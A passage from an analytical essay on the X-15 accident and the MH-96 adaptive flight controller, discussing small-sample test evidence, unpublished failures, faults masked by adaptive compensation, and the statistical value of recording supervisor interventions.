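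The X-15 accident partly separates the effects of these precautions, because two of them failed. The flight plan and configuration closely resembled those of the previous two flights, so the planned states were near past data. The important difference was the experiment in the wing-tip pod, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers hadn't required environmental testing because they didn't consider the equipment critical to flight. Its electrical noise would not have appeared in a comparison of planned speeds and altitudes, so staying close to past flights in those variables gave no protection against it.

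The X-15 programme also had a comparison group, which most accounts lack. The two aircraft with fixed gains made 134 of the 199 flights without a fatal accident. But if one fatal accident had been equally likely on every flight, it would have fallen on X-15-3 33% of the time (own calculation), and the aircraft also flew different missions. The case against the MH-96 therefore rests on the reconstruction of its oscillations rather than on the accident rate.

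The favourable results also rest on few tests. Even if all 14 tests of Guardrails count as successes and are treated as a random sample of dangerous situations, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). A rate that high is unlikely because engineers who understood the physics chose the tests, but the 14 results alone can't rule it out.

Published accounts probably also leave out failures. Åström's industrial examples are all successes, and people who abandon a controller because it performs badly have little reason to publish the result. Operators don't notice some failures at all. In its 65 flights, the MH-96 had eight electronic faults that only maintenance technicians found, because its redundant channels and adaptive gains kept the aircraft flying normally. The same compensation hid changes in trim that pilots normally use as cues. An operator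 who watches only the output of an adaptive loop may therefore not notice a problem until the controller runs out of control authority. The controller's gains and actuator effort give an earlier warning, as the servo movements did in 1967.

Recording every intervention by a fallback or a human supervisor would help with both problems. Interventions are much more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Distinguishing an intervention rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 140 flights per group, while distinguishing an accident rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5% takes about 1,550 (own calculations, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference). If operators also recorded the system's distance from past data and the size of the model error at each intervention, they could test which of the two predicts trouble.
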